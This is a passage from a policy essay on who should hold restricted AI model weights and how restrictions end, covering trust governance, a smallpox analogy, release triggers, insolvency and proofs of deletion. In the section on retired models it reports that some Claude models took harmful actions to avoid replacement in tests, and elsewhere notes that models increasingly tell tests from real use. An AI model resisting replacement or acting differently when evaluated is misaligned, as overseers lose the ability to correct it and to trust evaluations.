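OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to providing real power over releases. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation, not a trust, and since October 2025 it has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. It can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require safety changes, including halting the release of a model that otherwise meets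 the company's thresholds.

The committee does not hold the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group has assessed the risks. The committee can halt the release, but that would not automatically end the company's internal use of the model.

The Foundation owns 26% of the company, which creates a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust does not have. It can spend the proceeds on good causes, but it will have more to spend if OpenAI sells more. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreement. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considered the agreement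 stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are both on the safety committee, which Kolter chairs. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and joined the Foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A director who writes this publicly is probably willing to object, but he can't outvote the rest of the committee alone.

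The law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of discretion. They have to consider interests besides the shareholders', but they decide how to weigh them, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so neither company's legal form determines when it should withhold a model.

| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
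|---|---|---|
| Does it hold the weights? | No public evidence that it does | No |
| Does it choose directors? | Generally a majority, perhaps with one seat needing consent | All of them |
| Can it stop a release? | Through directors; a direct veto is unproven | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Does it profit from sales? | No | Yes, through its 26% stake |
| Who can hold it to its terms? | Anthropic and some stockholders | California's attorney general, among others |

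Neither Anthropic's trust nor the OpenAI Foundation combines the financial separation and the power that a good trustee would need. Anthropic's trust is more financially separate but has less power. The OpenAI Foundation can stop a release, but it owns a large share of the business that would lose money if it did.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox virus is an example of a dangerous material kept under outside supervision. The disease killed about 30% of the people who caught its main form. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The next year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after apparently catching the virus from a laboratory in her building, which made governments more willing to reduce how many laboratories kept it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer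 them. By 1984 only two declared collections remained.

The two known remaining stocks of smallpox virus are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, where Russia moved its stock from Moscow in 1994. The laboratories hold the virus, but they need WHO approval to do research with it. They send proposals to a WHO advisory committee, whose experts consider whether the work is essential for public health and whether it requires live virus.

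The WHO also sends teams of biosafety specialists to each laboratory, usually every two years. They inspect the containment systems, security, staff training and stock records, and the WHO publishes their reports. The WHO has no police or army to enforce its recommendations, but the United States and Russia have accepted the arrangement for decades, probably because each would be alarmed if the other abandoned it.

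The WHO's member states originally expected to destroy the smallpox virus. They missed target dates in the early 1990s, agreed on 30 June 1999, postponed destruction until 2002, and then postponed it again without setting a new date. Supporters of keeping the virus said that scientists needed it to develop and test vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and that undeclared stocks might exist because the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. Opponents replied that the known stocks were a danger and that much of the essential research was finished. The US approved a smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, but governments still could not agree on a date.

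The people who hold a restricted object can therefore have an interest in keeping it as well as in releasing it. Destroying the virus would end a field of research at both laboratories, and neither government wants to find out later that it needed a sample. A custodian of weights might similarly keep a model because there is always another experiment to run. Someone other than the custodian should decide when there is no longer a good reason to keep it.

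Physical stocks make some kinds of supervision possible that files do not:

| Task | Smallpox stocks | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors can compare vials with an inventory | They can check known copies, but not show that there are no others |
| Detecting theft | A missing vial may be noticed | The original remains after someone copies it |
| Transfer | The sender can give up its whole stock | The sender may secretly keep a copy |
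| Making more | Needs living cells and a suitable laboratory | Takes one command |
| Destruction | Ends the risk from that stock | Ends it only if nobody has another copy |

The stock of smallpox virus isn't perfectly finite either. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of it in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. Its genome has been public since the 1990s. In 2018 researchers in Canada published an account of making horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, at a reported cost of about $100,000. Guarding the vials in Atlanta and Siberia doesn't prevent someone from using the same approach to make smallpox.

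The WHO has responded by controlling some of the ways to make a new copy of the smallpox virus. Its rules forbid other laboratories to hold more than 20% of the genome and restrict the making of larger pieces. A government could likewise supplement custody of model weights by controlling the chips needed to run them, or access that would allow distillation. In both cases, custody offers less protection as other people learn to make what the custodian holds.

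### What to keep from the analogy

The most useful feature of a trust is that whoever holds the property doesn't benefit from it. A custodian has less reason to release a model early if its fee is the same whatever it decides, and less reason to keep the model too long if it can't use the model for itself. Either rule would improve on asking a developer to be responsible. It would also be useful to keep the weights out of reach of the custodian's creditors.

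People who compare custodians with trustees usually want custodians to explain their decisions too, but trust law is of limited help here. Trustees have to keep accounts and tell beneficiaries about the property, but in 1964 an English appeal court held that trustees of a family settlement did not generally have to disclose their reasons for how they distributed money. The judges worried that explanations would cause family quarrels. With restricted weights, explanations are partly meant to let people dispute decisions, because a hospital that is refused access may have good grounds to object. The law governing public agencies is a better model for a duty to give reasons.

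The word "trustee" can also mislead. Porcaro complains that people use "data trust" for so many arrangements that the term may lead users to expect protections that don't exist. A developer that calls itself a steward could create the same false expectations. The useful questions are whether someone can remove the steward, recover its profits or take it to court.

Courts might in principle develop new duties for custodians. Doctors, lawyers and trustees are all fiduciaries, people who must act loyally for someone who relies on them. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation of power, and vulnerability based on trust. He would apply fiduciary law to companies whose AI systems act as advisers or companions. The case for treating custodians of weights as fiduciaries is weaker under his test. The public is vulnerable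 to a leak, but it never delegated anything to the custodian, and "benefit humanity" is too vague a purpose to decide many disputes.

### A custodian with duties in a statute

A legislature could itself define a steward's purpose and duties. American law already does something similar for a president's official records, which belong to the United States and pass into the custody of the National Archives when the president leaves office. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 lets an outgoing president restrict access to certain categories for up to twelve years and sets out who may see the records sooner, so the archivist doesn't have to work out from general principles of loyalty whether to favor historians or the former president. Records are much less dangerous than some models, but the same basic method would work for both.

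A statute for restricted weights could contain these rules:

- Preventing serious harm to anyone, including people abroad, takes priority over wider access.
- The custodian has a fixed budget, and its senior staff own no shares in AI developers.
- The custodian may run a model only for testing or for another use that the release authority has approved.
- It gives written reasons for granting or refusing access.
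- Independent inspectors check the weights and the access records, and publish what they safely can.
- A named public official can sue the custodian for breaking its duties, and people it refuses can ask a court to review the decision.

In principle, the first rule would settle the example in which a release helps one country and harms the rest of the world. It would still need a threshold for "serious", because almost any useful model will cause some harm. Forbidding every risk would prevent the weights from ever being released, while letting the custodian weigh any harm against any benefit would give it nearly as much discretion as a developer has now.

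The statute could apply to whoever holds a model above a certain level of danger, including its developer, much as safety rules apply to whoever stores explosives. It wouldn't have to create a new agency or move any weights. A developer could continue to run the model while an outside body decided on releases and inspected the developer's internal use, which would avoid giving the state a usable copy. The statute would also deal with a gap in trust law, because its duties would apply to someone who obtained a stolen copy in good faith, once they knew what they had.

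A private trust has some advantages over a statute. One developer can create it without waiting for a legislature, and a new government can't easily rewrite it. A statute can be badly drafted, and its regulator may become too friendly with the companies it regulates or too obedient to a president. A statute also binds only people within the country's reach, so regulating a foreign laboratory with an equivalent model would require a separate law there or a treaty.

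Developers could therefore start with a trust while legislators argue about the details. A trustee in another country, paid a fixed fee, could hold one share of a divided key. The conditions for using that share would be published, and an official could sue the trustee for ignoring them. Anthropic's trust shows why those conditions should be public from the start. After three years and a share listing, outsiders still can't tell from its published terms whether the trust could stop a release.

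## Ending a restriction: release, transfer, preservation and deletion

Without a rule for ending a restriction, a custodian will probably keep postponing the decision, as governments have with destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks, or abandon the restriction when money runs short. The custodian can publish the weights, transfer them to someone else, store them after the model is retired, or destroy them. It should set the conditions for each option before it takes custody, because it may later have its own reasons to prefer one.

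### Triggers for release

The simplest trigger for ending a restriction is a date, as in an embargo on a research finding, because anyone can check whether it has passed. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading developers to publish small analogues of their models, includes a fixed delay before each release to allow for security concerns. But a date set in advance can't reflect what people later learn about the model, so it works better as a deadline for a review than as an order to publish.

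A passed risk evaluation tracks the danger more closely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that Concordia AI, a social enterprise, developed with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. Evaluators fine-tune the model to find the worst that someone could make it do, then rate it green, yellow or red. The developer can publish a green model, has to restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one until a new evaluation. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to security partners first, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An evaluation can still miss something, and Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

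A custodian could also keep a model that finds software flaws restricted until defenders have fixed those flaws, since the model would then be less dangerous. The condition has to name particular flaws and programs, because programmers keep introducing new flaws and the work as a whole never ends. It suits biology badly, where there may be nothing to patch. Tse and colleagues sensibly count a society's defences as part of the evaluation, so the same model could be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, but published weights would reach both societies.

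Finally, the custodian could release a model once a comparable one is already public, because publishing it would add little risk. But two models can perform equally well on average and still differ widely in the ability that led to the restriction. Developers can also take turns releasing models slightly riskier than the last, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. A custodian should therefore compare its model with what was public a year ago as well as with the newest open model.

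These triggers work best together. A date would force the custodian to hold an evaluation, and the evaluators would consider how far repairs had progressed and what was already public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the strongest open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than it. The gap was six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a three-month gap.

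Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not release some of their best models, and the index leaves out models without enough public results. The second reason matters a lot here because restricted models are the most likely to be missing from the index.

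The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

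AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations and they lacked active defenders. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to maximize their performance. The main uncertainty, which the results do not resolve, is whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later estimates vary just as much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's newer figure for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general scores on 3 December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was the best open model they had tested but trailed the leading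 American models by a wide margin in writing exploits.

A custodian should therefore plan for a range of perhaps three to seven months. These figures also measure the time between releases, so they don't show when a rival laboratory first had an equivalent model in private.

### What a restriction gains, in a hypothetical case

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. A comparable open model will appear in five months, and hospitals need three months to make repairs once they have access to the developer's model. If the developer publishes the model immediately, attackers and hospitals get it at the same time, and the hospitals are exposed for up to three months. If the developer restricts the model but gives hospitals access immediately, they finish repairs two months before attackers get anything comparable.

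More generally, let s be the number of months before defenders get access, r the months their repairs take, and L the months until a comparable open model appears. With a restriction, the number of months of exposure is

max(0, s + r − L)

and with immediate publication it is r. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Hypothetical case | s | r | L | Exposure with restriction | Exposure if published at once |
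|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals get access immediately | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Hospitals wait four months for access | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Repairs are slow | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The open model appears early | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first case, the restriction has provided most of its benefit by month three. For the next two months, it protects hospitals that are behind schedule and software with undiscovered flaws. After month five it helps very little, because attackers can use the open model and the cost is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with similar older closed models.

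Custodians should worry most about the second case. The restriction lasts just as long, but it shortens the hospitals' exposure by only one month because they spent most of the five months waiting for access.

### Openness by default or precaution

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do when nobody knows the numbers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit open release by default and restrict a model only if evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Otherwise, it argues, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies. It also argues that others can help prevent harm, for example banks by blocking payments and laboratories by controlling dangerous materials. The Wilson Center's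 *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US does to its own developers.

Defenders may need open models too. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued in a public letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The attack on Hugging Face that month supports their argument. When its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the break-in, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. A good trusted access programme could also have solved the problem, but only if it had admitted Hugging Face before the attack.

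The case for precaution starts from the fact that publication is irreversible, which AI Frontiers accepts. But it wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That became harder to believe in April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Advocates of openness had asked for evidence of danger, and much of it now exists for hacking. The evidence for other dangers may be weaker.

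Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories benefit from more scrutiny of open models, which critics such as David Sacks say could amount to regulatory capture. But Nvidia, which helped lead the July letter, sells the chips that open models run on.

They disagree less than they appear to. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. Tech Policy Press argues that the government's reasons for supervising closed models apply equally to open ones.

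When an evaluation is inconclusive, the developer should be free to publish if similar weights are already public. If the model has a dangerous ability that no public model has, it is better to wait, but the custodian should have to test again by a fixed date. Otherwise, uncertainty could justify keeping the model closed forever.

### Scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection

American laboratories have little commercial reason to publish even their older models. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* introduces a proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer to give them an incentive. Under the proposal, a laboratory could claim the antitrust protection the industry has requested only if it published capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

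The laboratories' request has some basis. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American companies are not working together to stop distillation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which discusses agreements to slow AI development, explains that existing antitrust exemptions only partly protect rivals that coordinate. In return, the public would get regular releases, which would let many hosting companies compete on price and give developers an American alternative to Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

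The schedule and the evaluation could conflict, though, because a laboratory that would rather not publish benefits if its model fails. One remedy would be to require the laboratory to publish a weaker model instead. "Capable" also needs a careful definition, since a laboratory could otherwise meet every deadline with a model nobody wants. The Manhattan Institute itself describes the range of suitable models as narrow, because they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

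### Mergers and insolvency

A restriction may outlast the company that imposed it, but if the company is acquired, this depends largely on whether the buyer purchases its shares or its assets. If the buyer purchases the shares, the developer still owns the weights and must still honour its contracts, but the new owner can choose directors who rewrite a voluntary safety policy. If the buyer purchases only the assets, it gets the weights and usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to. The seller's public promise not to release a model would probably not bind the buyer.

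Insolvency is harder because the people in charge have to raise money for creditors. In an American liquidation, a bankruptcy trustee does this by selling the company's property. Suppose a developer owes $1 billion and its only valuable asset is a restricted model. One bidder offers $900 million and plans to sell copies widely, while another offers $600 million and would keep the restriction. Refusing the higher bid would cost creditors $300 million to protect people who have no claim in the case.

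A contract gives limited protection when an American company goes bankrupt. The company can often abandon a contract that both sides still have to perform, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that it may never collect in full. Courts generally won't enforce a clause that ends a contract merely because one party has gone bankrupt, and they can approve sales of the company's property free of many earlier claims.

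Contract terms are more useful in an ordinary merger. The developer could promise its evaluators or investors that it will sell the weights only to a buyer that accepts the restriction in writing, and that it will stop using the model if control of the company changes without their consent. Threshold custody would help enforce these promises, since a buyer without enough key shares would get only an encrypted file. This works only if the developer has not kept a usable copy, and a court might order the key holders to cooperate.

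A statute can bind the buyer directly, and American nuclear law is a good precedent. A lender can take a mortgage on a reactor but needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take possession, and nobody can transfer a reactor's licence without the commission's consent. Operators must also set aside money to dismantle the plant. A law on restricted weights could likewise require approval for any buyer or lender that takes possession, and make developers keep a reserve to pay for security until a sale is complete. The reserve matters because a failing company may lose its security staff first. The US government can already block some foreign takeovers on national security grounds, but that power doesn't cover a careless American buyer.

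Bankruptcy law has a procedure for protecting personal data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with data on about 15 million customers, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect their privacy. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder won with a $305 million bid and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Bankruptcy law provides no similar official to represent the public when a dangerous model is for sale.

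### Keeping retired models

Developers retire models when newer ones replace them, and could simply delete the old weights. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. It gave four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that gentler arrangements for retirement will reduce this risk.
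- Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi considered these steps better than anything he had seen at other laboratories.

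A developer can keep a model's weights without letting anyone use them. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a plausible price for cloud storage, storing a file the size of Llama 3.1 405B costs about $200 a year. Running a model for the public costs far more, and Anthropic says the total rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but, as an exception, kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request. The company did not promise the same for other models.

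The commitment is awkward for restricted models in two ways. It lasts at least for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it may expire in an insolvency, just when somebody has to decide what happens to the weights. It also makes no exception for dangerous models, so Anthropic would break it by deleting a model that it had used internally and decided was too dangerous to keep.

### Proving that a file still exists

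Outsiders can't see whether a developer has kept its old weights. A proof of retrievability, a technique that the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski described in 2007, lets them check without receiving a usable copy. One version works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and adds some redundant data, so that it could rebuild the whole file from any 90% of the pieces.
2. It divides the result into numbered pieces and publishes a short digital fingerprint that depends on all of them.
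3. At intervals, a checker picks some of the numbers at random. The developer can't predict which.
4. The developer sends those pieces, with the extra hashes that link them to the published fingerprint.
5. The checker repeats the calculation. If the result matches the fingerprint, the developer still had those pieces.

The checker needs surprisingly few pieces. If a fraction f of them is missing and the checker asks for c, the chance of missing the loss is about

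(1 − f)ᶜ

The redundant data can replace any loss of less than 10%. If 10% is missing and the checker asks for 100 pieces, the chance of not noticing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The encryption keeps the pieces from revealing anything about the model.

The proof shows that the developer can still produce the file behind the fingerprint, but that file might never have been the right model. A developer could register random numbers or a weaker model and pass every check for thirty years. An auditor would have to check the weights at registration, which is as difficult as checking an escrow deposit. Attestation could help if a chip signed a statement that the registered file was the one answering customers' requests. Passing the checks also doesn't show that anyone still has the decryption key or the software needed to run the model.

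### Deletion

Deletion makes sense if a model is too dangerous to keep and nobody has a good enough use for it. The custodian starts with an inventory of servers, backups, training checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, and copies held by evaluators or cloud companies. It can then overwrite the drives or shred them while inspectors watch. If the copies are encrypted, destroying the key and all its backups has the same effect and is much faster, provided that nobody kept a decrypted copy.

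A proof of retrievability shows that someone has a file, because only someone with the file can answer the checker's questions. No similar test can show that every copy has been deleted, because someone with a secret copy can answer exactly as an honest person would. A checker can make a device fill its entire memory with fresh random data and send it back, which shows that the device has no room left for the old file but doesn't rule out a copy on another drive. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove deletion using quantum states, which nobody can copy, but weights are ordinary data, and anyone with access could have copied them beforehand.

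Investigators therefore have to rely partly on people's word that they have deleted their copies. Facebook obtained written assurances that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had deleted data about its users, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in writing. Such an order lets the authorities punish a lie if they discover it, but it doesn't help them find a hidden copy.

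Creditors may also need a reason to accept deletion. When the online toy shop Toysmart went bankrupt, it tried to sell its customer list, which it had promised to keep private. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. A government could likewise pay to have a bankrupt developer's weights destroyed, though the price would be much higher.

Deleting the weights also leaves defenders with nothing to test their defences against if a hidden copy turns up later. Before destroying the weights, a custodian should save the evaluation results, the file's fingerprint and a list of everyone who had access. Defenders would then know roughly what the model can do, and investigators would know whom to question first.
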